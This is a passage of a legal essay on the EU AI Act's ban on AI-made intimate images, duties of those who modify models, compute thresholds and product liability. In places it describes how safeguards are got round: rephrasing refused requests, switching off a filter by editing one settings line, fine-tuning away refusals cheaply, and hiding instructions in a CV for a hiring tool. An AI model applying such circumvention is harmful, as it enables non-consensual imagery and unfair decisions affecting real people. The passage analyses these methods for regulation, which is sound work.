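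The article joins the conditions for the ban with "and", so missing safeguards are not a separate ground, though Radel-Cormann's summary could give that impression. *AI-Generated CSAM* (2026), by INHOPE, the international association of internet hotlines, reads the conditions the same way. A provider with adequate safeguards therefore complies even if attempts to misuse its tool are foreseeable.

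Foreseeability is now easy to show, because after Grok no company whose software edits portraits can plausibly claim that it never thought of this. The term "reproducible" is harder to apply. It presumably excludes a result that nobody can obtain twice, but the article gives no failure rate. If a filter stops 999 of every 1,000 attempts, a single user will nearly always fail, but 100,000 attempts a day will still produce 100 forbidden pictures, each of a real person.

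The article and its recital set different standards for such a filter. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the outcome, while recital 12 accepts measures that "sufficiently reduce" its likelihood. A provider will quote the recital, but a regulator who quotes the article has the stronger argument, because a recital helps to interpret an article but cannot change its wording.

Recital 12 also says that measures are adequate if they both match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. Copying the market leaders is therefore not enough if their filters don't work. Köver notes that OpenAI and Google block requests for nude pictures of a person, but that people can get around those blocks. "Demonstrably" means that a provider needs test results, not just a description of its filter.

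The safeguards must withstand foreseeable circumvention, so a provider has to expect people to rephrase a refused request or look for a setting that turns the filter off. As the recital is worded, the safeguards do not have to withstand someone retraining the model.

The duty to correct misuse depends on how the provider releases its system. A provider that keeps control, for example by offering the system through a website, may have to track and report misuse. For others, recital 12 requires corrective measures only where they are reasonable given the release strategy, and it gives open-source release as an example. A developer who publishes weights therefore has less to do afterwards than one who keeps them, which seems to reward giving up control.

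On a stricter reading, a developer who cannot repair a model after release has more reason to get it right beforehand, and recital 12 mentions release strategy only in connection with correction. But under its sentence on prevention, measures should be reasonable "for the specific AI system", so an open-weight developer could still argue for some leniency there. If regulators accept that argument for both prevention and correction, the models that are hardest to fix will have the weakest safeguards.

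Neither the article nor the recital defines "significant technical modification". The term differs from the "substantial modification" that can turn Corwen into a provider, which does not depend on technical difficulty. Disabling the lock on Brindle's hiring tool with one click might be a substantial modification, but it would not be a technically significant one. Guidance on the older term will therefore not help much with the new one.

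### Three image generators

The first example is a photo-editing website whose filter looks for a short list of forbidden words. Nude pictures are not its purpose, so only the second part of the test matters. Users soon find wordings that the list misses, and the same wordings work again the next day, so the outcome is reproducible. Rephrasing a request does not modify the system. The website's remaining defence is its filter, which is poor. Recital 12 lists better measures, such as controls on the finished picture, and *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Kitson, 2026) also mentions safe prompt design.

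The website is in breach, and a chatbot that behaved today as Grok did in early 2026 very probably would be too. The breach is fairly easy to fix, though. According to Köver, the ban on a general tool covers only the part that makes the forbidden material, so the website could block edits that expose the bodies of real people and keep the rest running. A website with strong filters would probably still comply if a specialist got past them once after weeks of trying, provided it then fixed the flaw.

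The second case is an open-weight image model with a separate filter that anyone can turn off by changing one line in a settings file. Without the filter, the model makes nude pictures of real people on request. Changing one line is hardly a *significant* technical modification, so these pictures are easy to produce. The filter is also not an adequate safeguard, because the developer could foresee that people would turn it off. Unless the model has some other protection, such as training to refuse these requests or the absence of suitable images from its training data, its release breaks the ban.

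The developer's one serious defence is that Article 5 prohibits certain AI *systems*, and weights alone are only a model. This defence is weak if the developer also publishes software that runs the model, because it has then released something people can use. If it publishes only the weights, the question is open. Recital 12 discusses open-source releases, so the legislators evidently did not mean to exclude such developers altogether, but a recital cannot make a model legally count as a system.

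It would be unsatisfactory if the defence worked, because a developer could then escape the ban by leaving out the interface, which others can usually write easily. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann wanted safeguards in the underlying models as well as in the way people enter requests. The final article mentions a system's training and architecture, so a regulator can examine the model itself, but the article still applies only where there is a system.

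In the third case, the developer removes nude pictures from the training data and trains the model to refuse. Someone else then collects new pictures and retrains the model until it makes the forbidden material. That is surely a significant technical modification, and the original developer has not broken the ban. The person who retrained the model breaks the ban if they supply the result in a usable system, because making the forbidden material is now its intended purpose. Köver reads the new rules the same way, saying that the altered version counts as a new development and that the modifier is responsible for it.

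The case gets harder if the modifier shares the retraining as a small add-on file that others can combine with the original model in a minute. The original developer will say that the retraining was significant, whoever did it. A regulator could reply that ordinary users can now get the same result with almost no work, and that the developer could foresee such files. The developer seems to have the better argument on the day of release, before any add-on exists. That argument is much weaker if the developer later releases a second version that works with the same add-ons.

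The falling cost of retraining raises a similar difficulty. If "significant" refers to effort, the threshold will move as retraining gets cheaper, and a safeguard that satisfied the law in 2026 might not satisfy it for a new model in 2028. If it refers to the type of change, so that any retraining counts, the threshold stays fixed but protects fewer people each year. The first reading fits the purpose of the law better, since a fake picture harms its victim regardless of the type of change that made it possible. But it requires developers to predict how other people's tools will improve.

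Of the three cases, most of the pressure falls on the developer who ships a capable model with a removable filter. A website can repair its filter, and a developer who cleaned its training data can point to the work someone else had to do, but this developer can do neither. Its cheapest way to comply may be to keep certain pictures out of the training data, since nobody can switch that safeguard off like a filter.

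### Draft guidelines and an unclear standard

Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the European Commission opened a consultation on draft guidelines for the two bans as they took effect. The consultation runs until 8 January 2027, so providers had to comply from 2 December while the official explanation of their obligations was still a draft. This hardly matters for a site that sells nude pictures of strangers, but a company that has to decide whether its filter "reliably" prevents something can fairly complain about the lack of final guidance.

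Guidelines could clarify several of the questions above without any change to the law, including whether bare weights count as a system, whether "significant" refers to effort or to the type of change, and what tests a provider should run before release. An acceptable failure rate would also be useful, but it should vary between tools, because a filter that fails once in 1,000 attempts does far more damage on a large social network than in a program with 50 users. Guidelines do not bind the courts, so a provider that follows them could still lose a case.

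The penalties make the uncertainty more serious. According to *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026), a provider that breaks either ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the lower figure is the limit. A nudification site with a turnover of €2 million therefore risks at most €140,000, while a technology company with a turnover of €10 billion risks €700 million. Large companies with general tools thus face the heaviest fines, and the standard is least clear for them.

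Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann raised their objections in April 2026, before the text was final. They argued that nobody can guarantee a safeguard will never fail, and that users trade new ways around safeguards in online forums. They wanted the ban to exempt systems whose safeguards people can bypass only with considerable effort. If a third party removes a model's protections to build its own application, they wanted that party, not the original developer, to be liable. They warned that overregulation could otherwise endanger open-source development. Köver adds that the market would then be left to the few large companies that already dominate it.

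The final text meets much of this. It requires only "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, and its reference to significant technical modification serves roughly the same purpose as the "considerable effort" wording AlgorithmWatch wanted. Recital 14 relies on the same limits to defend the bans as proportionate interferences with free expression and the freedom to conduct a business. The main difference concerns safeguards that are easy to remove. AlgorithmWatch's brief would put liability on whoever removed them, but under Article 5(1a), a developer whose filter can be disabled by changing one line of code can be in breach even if someone else made the change.

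The final text is better than the brief on that point. A developer who knows that most people can switch off its filter in seconds has not really supplied a safeguard, and someone who switches it off at home has no duties under the Act. Someone who alters the system may also be liable if they supply the altered version to others. Nothing in Article 5(1a) prevents both them and the developer from being liable.

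Vagueness also has some advantages. A rule that listed approved filters would soon be out of date, and developers would install the listed filter and stop thinking about safeguards. The present wording obliges them to keep up with the best comparable providers. But this approach depends on regulators being able to tell a good safeguard from a bad one, and the first results were modest. NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026) reported on 3 December that nine of the ten most popular nudification websites were still accessible in the EU. These sites seem to fail the simplest part of the test, intended purpose, so clearer guidelines would not have taken them offline.

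### What older duties ask of developers

The two bans concern sexual images only. If someone removes a model's safeguards so that it helps with a cyberattack or guesses applicants' religion, any protection has to come from other parts of the Act. The closest provision for high-risk AI systems is Article 15(5), which requires them to be resilient against unauthorised third parties who try to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Its examples include tampering with training data and feeding the system inputs designed to cause errors.

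For Brindle's hiring tool, Article 15(5) would cover an applicant who hides instructions in a CV so that the tool ranks it first, and an intruder who breaks in and changes the scoring. It offers little protection when Corwen's manager turns off the lock that holds back rejections, because the manager uses a menu that Brindle provided and a password that Brindle issued.

Brindle could use its licence to forbid the change, then argue that the article covers Corwen because the manager acted without authorisation. That argument stretches the article's wording a long way, because Corwen would still be Brindle's customer and not obviously a "third party", and a setting that works as designed is not a vulnerability. Recital 37 of the Digital Omnibus on AI fits the narrower reading, since it describes the danger as attacks by third parties. Brindle's other duties, such as designing the tool with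 foreseeable misuse in mind, are a better basis for requiring a lock that a manager cannot casually turn off.

The Omnibus added a shortcut for complying with Article 15 but did not rewrite it. A high-risk system that also falls under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's security law for digital products, counts as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets the relevant conditions in that Act. This saves Brindle a second set of paperwork and confirms that the EU treats the matter mainly as one of keeping intruders out.

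Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose AI models that pose systemic risk to evaluate the models (including through adversarial testing), assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents, and keep the models and their physical infrastructure secure. The security duty helps against theft of the weights, but not against someone downloading weights that the developer chose to publish. The duty to mitigate risk is the useful one in that case, because a refusal that disappears after a little fine-tuning mitigates very little once the model is public.

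The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice spells this out, though the article does not. Independent experts drafted the code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter asks for mitigations that withstand adversarial pressure, such as fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to answer requests it would otherwise refuse). Developers must consider their release strategy. The natural conclusion is that open-weight models need more robust mitigations, since outsiders can do more to them. The new bans mention release strategy only as a reason to expect less correction after release.

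The code is voluntary. By August 2025, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed it. xAI, the developer of Grok, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta, which publishes the weights of its Llama models, refused to sign. Article 55 binds every provider of such a model whether or not it signs, but a company that has not signed must show the Commission another adequate way of complying. Signing does not guarantee compliance either, because under Recital 41 of the Omnibus, codes of practice do not create a presumption of conformity.

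Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can enforce these duties by evaluating models before release, restricting access to them, and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The maximum fine is less than half that for breaking the image bans, although the worst misuse of these models could do damage on a much larger scale.

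The rules' limited coverage is a bigger problem than the fines. Popular open-weight image generators have been trained with far less compute than the threshold for systemic risk. The Code's safety chapter also concentrates on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, large-scale manipulation and loss of human control, so even if Alder's model were above the threshold, its refusal to guess an applicant's religion would probably not count as a mitigation of systemic risk. Neither Article 55 nor the new bans would stop Alder from publishing the model, even if it knew that an afternoon of fine-tuning removes that refusal.

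## The case for holding whoever changes the system responsible

Defenders of open models think it is acceptable for Alder to publish a model whose refusals someone can remove in an afternoon. They argue that Alder has done its part by training the refusals in, and that whoever removes them should be responsible for the consequences. Similarly, a garage that disconnects a lorry's speed limiter is to blame for the speeding, even if the factory could have put the limiter somewhere harder to reach.

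### Why defenders of open models blame the modifier

Supporters of this approach argue, in part, that publishing a model's weights exposes it to scrutiny. A researcher who tests a closed model sees only what the company's interface returns, and the company can replace the model before anyone repeats the test. Researchers who have the weights on their own machines do not need the developer's permission to rerun a test years later, look inside the model for the cause of a failure, or find out whether a safeguard works as the developer claims.

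Open weights also let small firms compete with the few companies that can afford to train a leading model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, report that Hugging Face hosted more than 200,000 text-generation models in mid-2025. The number of open generative AI projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site, nearly doubled in 2024 to almost 150,000. Özcan and colleagues infer from studies of open-source software and open science that this activity makes people richer, but they admit that direct evidence is limited.

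The argument from independence matters most to countries without large data centres. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) cites research that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the chips that AI needs. A government elsewhere can hardly train its own model, but it can download one and adapt it. Europe is much better equipped, but a German hospital that runs a downloaded model still benefits because no foreign supplier can raise the price or withdraw the model.

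Gomes also argues that restricting open models could make things less safe, by pushing people towards smuggled chips, foreign providers and tools that nobody monitors. The evidence for this is indirect. In one survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% of organisations suspected or knew that staff were using public AI tools their employer had banned. That shows that people get around bans at work, but not how many would turn to something more dangerous if developers stopped publishing weights.

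Safeguards can also be removed from closed models. Gomes describes an experiment in which researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to undo the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, for less than $0.20. A ban on publishing weights would not have prevented this. The company running such a service can still intervene, however, and it may also keep the legal responsibility, because under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), control over the weights is an important factor in deciding who has modified a model.

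The remaining argument, about fault, matters most for the law. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, propose keeping a copy of the original model and running the same tests on it and the altered version. If only the altered version behaves badly, it is reasonable to attribute the problem to whoever altered it. In their view, the original developer should generally not be liable for risks that arise only from someone else's application, except in narrow cases such as a failure to warn about known limitations.

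This test is a good way to find out who caused a problem, but when someone has removed a safeguard, the original model will always pass because it still has that safeguard. Alder is therefore cleared no matter how easily the refusals can be removed. The test also treats all modifiers alike, although some cause problems by accident and are not much to blame. Özcan and colleagues point to research in which well-meaning users accidentally weakened a model's safety training, and standard tests often failed to detect it.

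### How Article 25 moves responsibility

Product-safety law can assign duties when a specified event occurs, without deciding who is to blame. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, someone becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if they put their own name or trademark on it, substantially modify it and it remains high-risk, or change the intended purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk. The modifier's motives do not matter, nor does whether the change made the system safer or more dangerous.

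Corwen's IT department and its repurposed chatbot have already illustrated the last two. The first, rebranding, requires no technical work. If Corwen sells Brindle's hiring tool to other shops as "CorwenHire", it becomes the provider, although the two firms can allocate the obligations differently by contract. The rule makes sense because buyers will trust Corwen's name and take their complaints to Corwen. In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* (2025), Endal, Vcric and colleagues, who advise or run businesses that build on AI, find rebranding and repurposing fairly straightforward but substantial modification more difficult.

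Brindle can influence which changes count as substantial by planning for them. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), a paper on fine-tuned models, points out that a provider describes planned changes in the system's technical documentation. If Brindle writes there that customers will retrain the tool every quarter on their own hiring records, and assesses this in advance, Corwen can retrain it this way and remain a deployer. But Brindle then has to vouch for versions it has never seen. The paper argues that in such cases the provider should declare accuracy for the retraining method, because tests on one version do not measure the next. A cautious provider will therefore plan for very few changes, and its customers will become providers more often.

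Once responsibility has moved, the new provider needs information that only the old one has. The Digital Omnibus on AI sets out the help that Brindle owes Corwen, from documentation to access for testing. For safeguards, the most valuable item is probably the known failure modes. Brindle may know from its own experiments that the tool starts guessing applicants' religion after certain kinds of retraining. Without Brindle's help, Corwen could discover this only by retraining the tool in the same way. The provision sets no deadline for the help and does not specify who pays for it.

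The duty does not apply to a provider that has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Brindle cannot use this exception because its hiring tool is already high-risk, but a company that sells a general chatbot can. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, a provider is presumed to intend high-risk uses if it presents a system as broadly applicable and does not exclude them. If the chatbot company excludes those uses in its sales material and instructions, it can avoid both the high-risk rules and the duty to help anyone who ignores the exclusion.

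Companies already arrange their business around such exclusions. Endal and colleagues describe Unique AI, a Swiss firm that supplies AI agents to banks and insurers. After taking legal advice, it concluded that it is a distributor rather than a provider for most of its clients, partly because it leaves the underlying model unchanged and rules out high-risk uses. Another firm in their article excluded high-risk uses in its policy and also limited them by technical means, although Article 25 requires only a clear statement of the exclusion.

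Defenders of open models see the exception as fair, because a company that turns a chatbot into a hiring tool against the supplier's instructions can hardly expect the supplier's help. It is less satisfactory for job applicants, because the company legally responsible for the tool may know the least about how its safeguards fail. In *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers*, Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) warn that those who modify a system without enough information may be unable to identify or reduce the risks they create.

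### What the open-source exemptions leave in place

Three provisions favour free and open-source releases. The exemption for AI systems, in Article 2(12), does not cover high-risk uses, prohibited practices or uses subject to the transparency rules. Those categories contain most of the Act's duties for systems, so the exemption removes fewer duties than its wording suggests. Volunteers who release a free CV-ranking tool for employers have a provider's duties, just as Brindle does.

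Article 53(2) exempts providers of general-purpose models from drawing up technical documentation for the authorities and from supplying documentation to companies that build on the model. A related provision exempts providers outside the EU from appointing a representative there. Exempt providers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. It doesn't directly affect safeguards, because Article 53 doesn't require any.

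The conditions in the Commission's guidelines are strict. Anyone must be free to use, modify and redistribute the model, and the developer must publish its weights and information on its architecture and usage, including its capabilities and limitations. Research-only licences do not qualify, nor do licences that require a separate agreement once a product has a certain number of users. The developer may not charge for the model, show advertisements to users on the only site that hosts it, or collect users' personal data in return, except strictly for security.

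Licences may include proportionate safety terms that restrict *use* in dangerous applications. The guidelines have no similar allowance for *modification*, which they describe as a right to alter the model without restrictions. Alder could therefore probably forbid people to use its model to build weapons and keep the exemption, but it might lose the exemption if it forbade them to remove the model's refusals. A ban on removing refusals would also be hard to enforce. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that Meta's models were used for Chinese military purposes even though the licence prohibited this.

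The third provision, Article 25(4), concerns suppliers of parts for high-risk AI systems. The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information and technical access that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers who publish free and open-source tools or components are exempt, but the exemption does not cover general-purpose models. Alder must therefore apparently have a written agreement with Brindle, but someone who publishes a free program for reading PDF files does not need one.

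It is hard to see how that would work, because Alder does not know who downloads its model, and Article 53(2) may exempt it from writing the documentation that the agreement would presumably cover. Standard terms on the download page might count as a written agreement, but the article does not settle this. A firm in Brindle's position would be wise to ask for the information before building anything, while it can still choose another model.

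### A third of the original computing power

Article 25 covers changes to AI systems, but the Act has no equivalent article for changes to models. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) explains that a recital on fine-tuning models "into new models" and the general definition of a provider together suggest that someone who modifies a model can become a provider. The Commission's guidelines fill the gap by treating a modifier as the provider of the modified model only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a difference is that the modification used more than a third of the original model's computing power.

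For large language models of the usual design, the guidelines allow a simple estimate:

compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and parts of words in the training text. The six is the number of operations each parameter needs per token, roughly two to process the token and four to work out how to adjust the parameter.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold for modifiers is a third of that, 1.2 × 10^25. Fine-tuning the model on 1.5 million tokens, about as much text as a dozen novels, takes 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^6) = 3.6 × 10^18 operations, less than one three-millionth of the threshold.

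The number of parameters is the same in both calculations, so only the amount of text matters. To become a provider, the modifier would have to train the model on more than five trillion tokens. Even a fine-tune on 1.5 billion tokens, a thousand times larger than the one above, would use less than one three-thousandth of that.

If modifiers don't know the original model's training compute and can't estimate it, a fixed threshold applies instead. For original models with systemic risk, presumably including this one, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23. The small fine-tune still used less than one 900,000th of the systemic-risk threshold.

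Making a model stop refusing takes very little text, far less than teaching it a new language. Someone who removes a model's safeguards will therefore almost never become a model provider under the one-third threshold. Gomes calls this a blind spot because the changes that matter most for safety fall below the level regulators examine.

The wider test gives the Commission some discretion. Removing the refusals from a very capable model could change its systemic risk significantly, however little computing power it took, and the guidelines call the one-third threshold only an indicative criterion. But the Commission's FAQ says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, and it gives the one-third threshold as the specific condition. A modifier who relied on the FAQ could fairly object if the Commission later applied the wider test. For a model without systemic risk, the wider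 test may not help at all, because a model that used to refuse to guess people's religion was arguably capable of guessing it all along.

The Commission has a reasonable defence. Gomes reports that Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, and that users increasingly publish adaptations of other people's models. Many of these must be harmless, such as a model fine-tuned on Danish contract law or a hospital's abbreviations. If every fine-tune made someone a provider, thousands of hobbyists and small firms would have to write copyright policies and training summaries, and the AI Office would have to supervise them all. A modifier can at least estimate computing power without a laboratory. The guidelines also describe the threshold as forward-looking, since few modifications meet it now but more may do so as modifiers use more computing power. The Commission says it may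 change its approach.

This explains well why the law should spare harmless modifiers, but not why computing power should be the main way to identify the others. Endal and colleagues report that participants in the public consultation pointed out the same weakness and that the AI Office acknowledged it.

### Other places to draw the line

Lowering the compute threshold would not solve the problem. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* describes an earlier version of the guidelines that set a fixed threshold of roughly 3 × 10^21 operations for every model. The fine-tune on 1.5 million tokens would still have been more than 800 times below it. A threshold of 3 × 10^18 would catch that fine-tune, but it would also catch a hospital that trains a small model of 8 billion parameters on 100 million tokens of its own medical guidelines, which takes 4.8 × 10^18 operations.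 The harmless change here uses more computing power than the dangerous one, so any threshold low enough to catch the dangerous change would also catch the harmless one.

Computing power is also an imperfect guide to changes in capability. *Beyond Training* (2026) lists techniques that can produce leading capabilities with training below the legal thresholds, including fine-tuning a smaller model and letting a model compute longer when it answers.

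Hacker and Holweg would keep a compute threshold but combine it with "consequence scanning", or checking whether a change introduces a new risk or amplifies an old one. According to *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, they would treat jailbreaking and related interventions as substantial changes, but not minor fine-tuning. They also want joint testing of the original and modified models, a database of modifications, and simpler compliance for small firms.

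Their test uses the right criterion, and checking a modified model can be quick. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, a full audit of fine-tuning methods like those in the paper took minutes to hours of computing time. Knowing what to look for is harder, since a firm that adapts a model to legal drafting may not think to test whether the model now gives advice on making explosives. The test would help most with careful firms that damage a safeguard by accident. Someone who removes the refusals on purpose already knows the consequences and is unlikely to report them.

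A rule about purpose would reach those people more directly. Williams and colleagues mention a British bill that would make it a crime to optimise an AI model for creating child sexual abuse material, and the EU's new image bans likewise cover systems whose intended purpose is to make the banned images. A broader version could cover anyone who publishes a model to offer it without its safeguards. It would not apply to the hospital, however much computing power the hospital used. But safety researchers also remove refusals to find out what a model can do. The rule would need an exception for them, and some people would claim it dishonestly.

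Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, would allocate duties according to principles that include control, foreseeability and benefit. The stranger who strips the safeguards from Alder's model controls the change, but Alder could foresee it and may benefit commercially from the popularity of a model that people can alter freely. The principles therefore support dividing responsibility between the two, but give little guidance on where to draw the line.

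Any of these tests would also have to come with different duties, because most modifiers who become model providers take on few obligations, and these cover only the modification. If the stranger became a provider, the law would mainly require a copyright policy and a published summary of the data used to remove the refusals. It would also require some technical documentation, unless the stranger released the result under a free licence. Article 53 would not require them to restore the refusals. However, a modifier who becomes the provider of a model with systemic risk must notify the Commission and assess and mitigate the model's risks, so a better test would make the most difference for the most capable models.

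Williams and colleagues do not think rules for modifiers can replace rules for original developers. The original developers cannot predict every change, but they are few and usually well resourced. Williams and colleagues expect the law will have to require these developers to reduce the risks of later modification, and would keep direct duties for modifiers who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. That seems the better view because, although the modifier may well deserve most of the blame, a rule that depends on finding the modifier protects nobody when the modifier is anonymous.

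### Product liability for altered AI

Fines under the AI Act do not compensate injured people, but the new Product Liability Directive, (EU) 2024/2853, lets them claim damages. The directive covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI systems, as a product. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but they need not prove carelessness.

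The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and loss of private data. If a company strips the safeguards from a model and sells it as a health adviser, a diabetic who receives advice from it to stop taking insulin can claim under the directive. An applicant whom Brindle's tool rejects because of a guess about their religion would have to rely on discrimination law instead, unless the rejection caused one of these kinds of damage.

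The directive also treats someone as a product's manufacturer if they substantially modify it outside the original manufacturer's control and then supply it to others or put it into service. They are not liable if they prove that the damage came from a part of the product that their change did not affect.

Where product-safety rules set a threshold for substantial modification, the directive uses it. Otherwise, the change must alter the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's risk assessment did not foresee, and must also create a new hazard, change the nature of the hazard or increase the risk. Removing an AI health adviser's refusals would seem to meet this test, however little computing power it took, but the claim would be harder to make if the manufacturer's assessment had foreseen the change.

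Hacker and Holweg argue that the two laws should match exactly, so that whoever becomes a new provider under the AI Act also becomes a new manufacturer under the directive. This would work well with their own risk-based test, but it would be a mistake with the one-third line, because people who remove safeguards would escape liability as well as the provider's duties. The Commission's guidelines do not apply to liability law, so courts can judge the removal of safeguards by the risk it adds.

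The original developer does not automatically escape liability. It has a defence if the defect probably did not exist when it released the product, and Alder would point out that its model's refusals worked then. The patient could reply that a model whose refusals are so easy to remove was defective from the start, since the directive takes reasonably foreseeable use into account. If a court agreed, Alder could not reduce the compensation it owes the patient by blaming the modifier. It is also unsettled whether a file of weights alone counts as software or as information, which the directive does not treat as a product.

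The directive does not cover free and open-source software that is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a hobbyist who posts an altered model for free is probably exempt. Alder is a company, and giving the weights away does not prove that it acted non-commercially, especially if it collects personal data in return. A business that builds the hobbyist's model into a product it sells is liable for the model's defects and may be unable to recover the compensation it pays from the hobbyist. This gives businesses a good reason to check where a free model comes from. If someone runs the altered model at home and uses it to hurt another person, the victim probably has no manufacturer to sue and must bring an ordinary claim against the user.

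## The case for lighter and later duties, and the reply

Under the original AI Act, Brindle would have had to show from 2 August 2026 that recruiters could oversee its hiring tool effectively, but the draft European standard on human oversight only came out on 7 August. People who want lighter and later duties point to firms like this, which are willing to comply but cannot find out what compliance involves. The Digital Omnibus on AI met many of their demands. Trade unions, data protection authorities and civil society groups think it conceded too much.

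### Why firms asked for more time

In recital 2 of the Omnibus, the European Union's legislators say that late standards and late national authorities made the burden of compliance "heavier than expected". They add in recital 40 that keeping the original date risked a significant increase in costs. Without a standard, Brindle would have had to pay lawyers and engineers to work out what effective oversight means. It might then have had to redesign its screens a year later to meet the standard, whereas a large competitor can afford to do that work twice.

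The missing standards are the weaker part of this argument. In *First thoughts on the Digital Omnibus*, Caroli points out that standards are voluntary, whereas the Act cannot work without national enforcement bodies, and therefore considers the member states' delays the more substantial cause. The same governments then approved the postponement in the Council.

A shortage of bodies that assess products also delayed preparations, but the shortage matters less for hiring tools than for medical devices. Among the uses the Act lists as sensitive, only biometric systems may currently need an outside assessor, so Brindle would check its own tool. Corwen, as a deployer, has even less reason to wait. It depends on Brindle for instructions, but it can give a recruiter training, authority and enough time without a European standard.

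The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, drew attention to this difference between providers and deployers. Their *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026) accepts that some reasons for delay were at least partly objective, but asks the legislators to consider keeping the original date for certain obligations, such as transparency. The legislators postponed all the high-risk duties together.

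Manufacturers complained that a machine with an AI safety component had to be assessed twice, once under the AI Act and once under machinery law. The Act already let them combine checks on AI with their existing risk and quality procedures, but they still had to satisfy both laws. EUROGIP, a French occupational-safety body, expects the Omnibus to remove the duplicate assessment.

The Omnibus also extends some of the relief for small firms, such as simplified technical documentation, to companies with fewer than 750 employees and a turnover of up to €150 million. The EDPB and EDPS objected that a company's size may be a poor indicator of the harm its systems can do. Brindle, for example, could have 300 employees and still rank millions of applicants.

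Stan (2026) reports in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that companies find the EU's wider deregulation drive too slow, while digital-rights groups say it goes too far. According to a business view published by the EESC, an EU advisory committee of employers, unions and other groups, the Commission's digital proposals are only a first step.

### More time, same rules

Some critics of overregulation also criticise the amendment. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026) that the Act's problems lie mainly in its design and that the Omnibus only delayed its deadlines. The standards have to work in fields as different as healthcare, policing and education, so one that suits hospitals may be nearly meaningless for the police. Few assessment bodies are qualified under all the laws that can apply to one product.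 A provider that could not comply in 2026 because there was no standard may still not have one when the new deadline arrives. This uncertainty favours companies with plenty of lawyers and money.

Raposo is right that postponing a deadline does not produce a standard. But most of these examples concern unfinished work rather than excessive duties, so they are at least as good a reason to finish the standards and train more assessors as to cut requirements. The article does not name an oversight duty that the EU should drop, and its example of a good amendment, the new ban on AI-made intimate images, adds a duty. The outlook for standards has also improved a little, because the Commission listed the first harmonised standard, on quality management, seven weeks after the article appeared.

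### The new dates

The high-risk duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, sixteen months later than planned, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, a year later than planned. Human oversight is among the postponed safeguards, as AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus* points out, although employers, schools and police forces already use such systems. Data protection and discrimination law still apply to Corwen's tool, but an official who finds one recruiter checking 1,000 rankings a day cannot yet object under Article 26.

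The Commission had proposed that the duties apply six months after it confirmed that adequate support was available, or twelve months after for regulated products, and by the present dates at the latest. Denmark, in comments circulated within the Council of the EU, preferred definitive deadlines, and the EDPB and EDPS questioned whether a movable deadline would undermine legal certainty. The legislators fixed the start at the latest dates the Commission had proposed. Firms can now plan, but job applicants can no longer gain protection sooner if the standards are ready early.

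Negotiators for the Parliament and the member states reached the deal on 7 May 2026. Kiorri (2026), in *The EU simplified its toughest AI law*, reports that supporters called the deal a pragmatic way to cut red tape, while critics saw it as a concession to Big Tech. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 423 votes in favour, 57 against and 174 abstentions, about a quarter of the total.

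*The AI Omnibus* (2026), a joint analysis by European Digital Rights (EDRi) and eight other organisations, warns that companies will learn to treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. This prediction is reasonable, because firms can repeat the argument that won them this delay if the oversight standard is still unfinished in autumn 2027.

### Systems already on the market

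Many systems will be exempt from the duties even after these dates. Under Article 111(2), the Act's high-risk rules apply to a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Under Recital 39, once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model before that date, it can keep selling others without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same.

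Suppose Brindle sells its tool to a single bakery on 30 November 2027. When Corwen buys the same version in March 2029, fifteen months after the deadline, the exemption also covers that sale. A rival that launches a similar tool on 3 December 2027 has to meet every requirement from its first sale. In June 2029, Brindle replaces the language model inside its tool with one that scores applicants differently. This is very probably a significant change, so Brindle must carry out a conformity assessment and design the new version for effective oversight, and the customers who use it must assign competent overseers.

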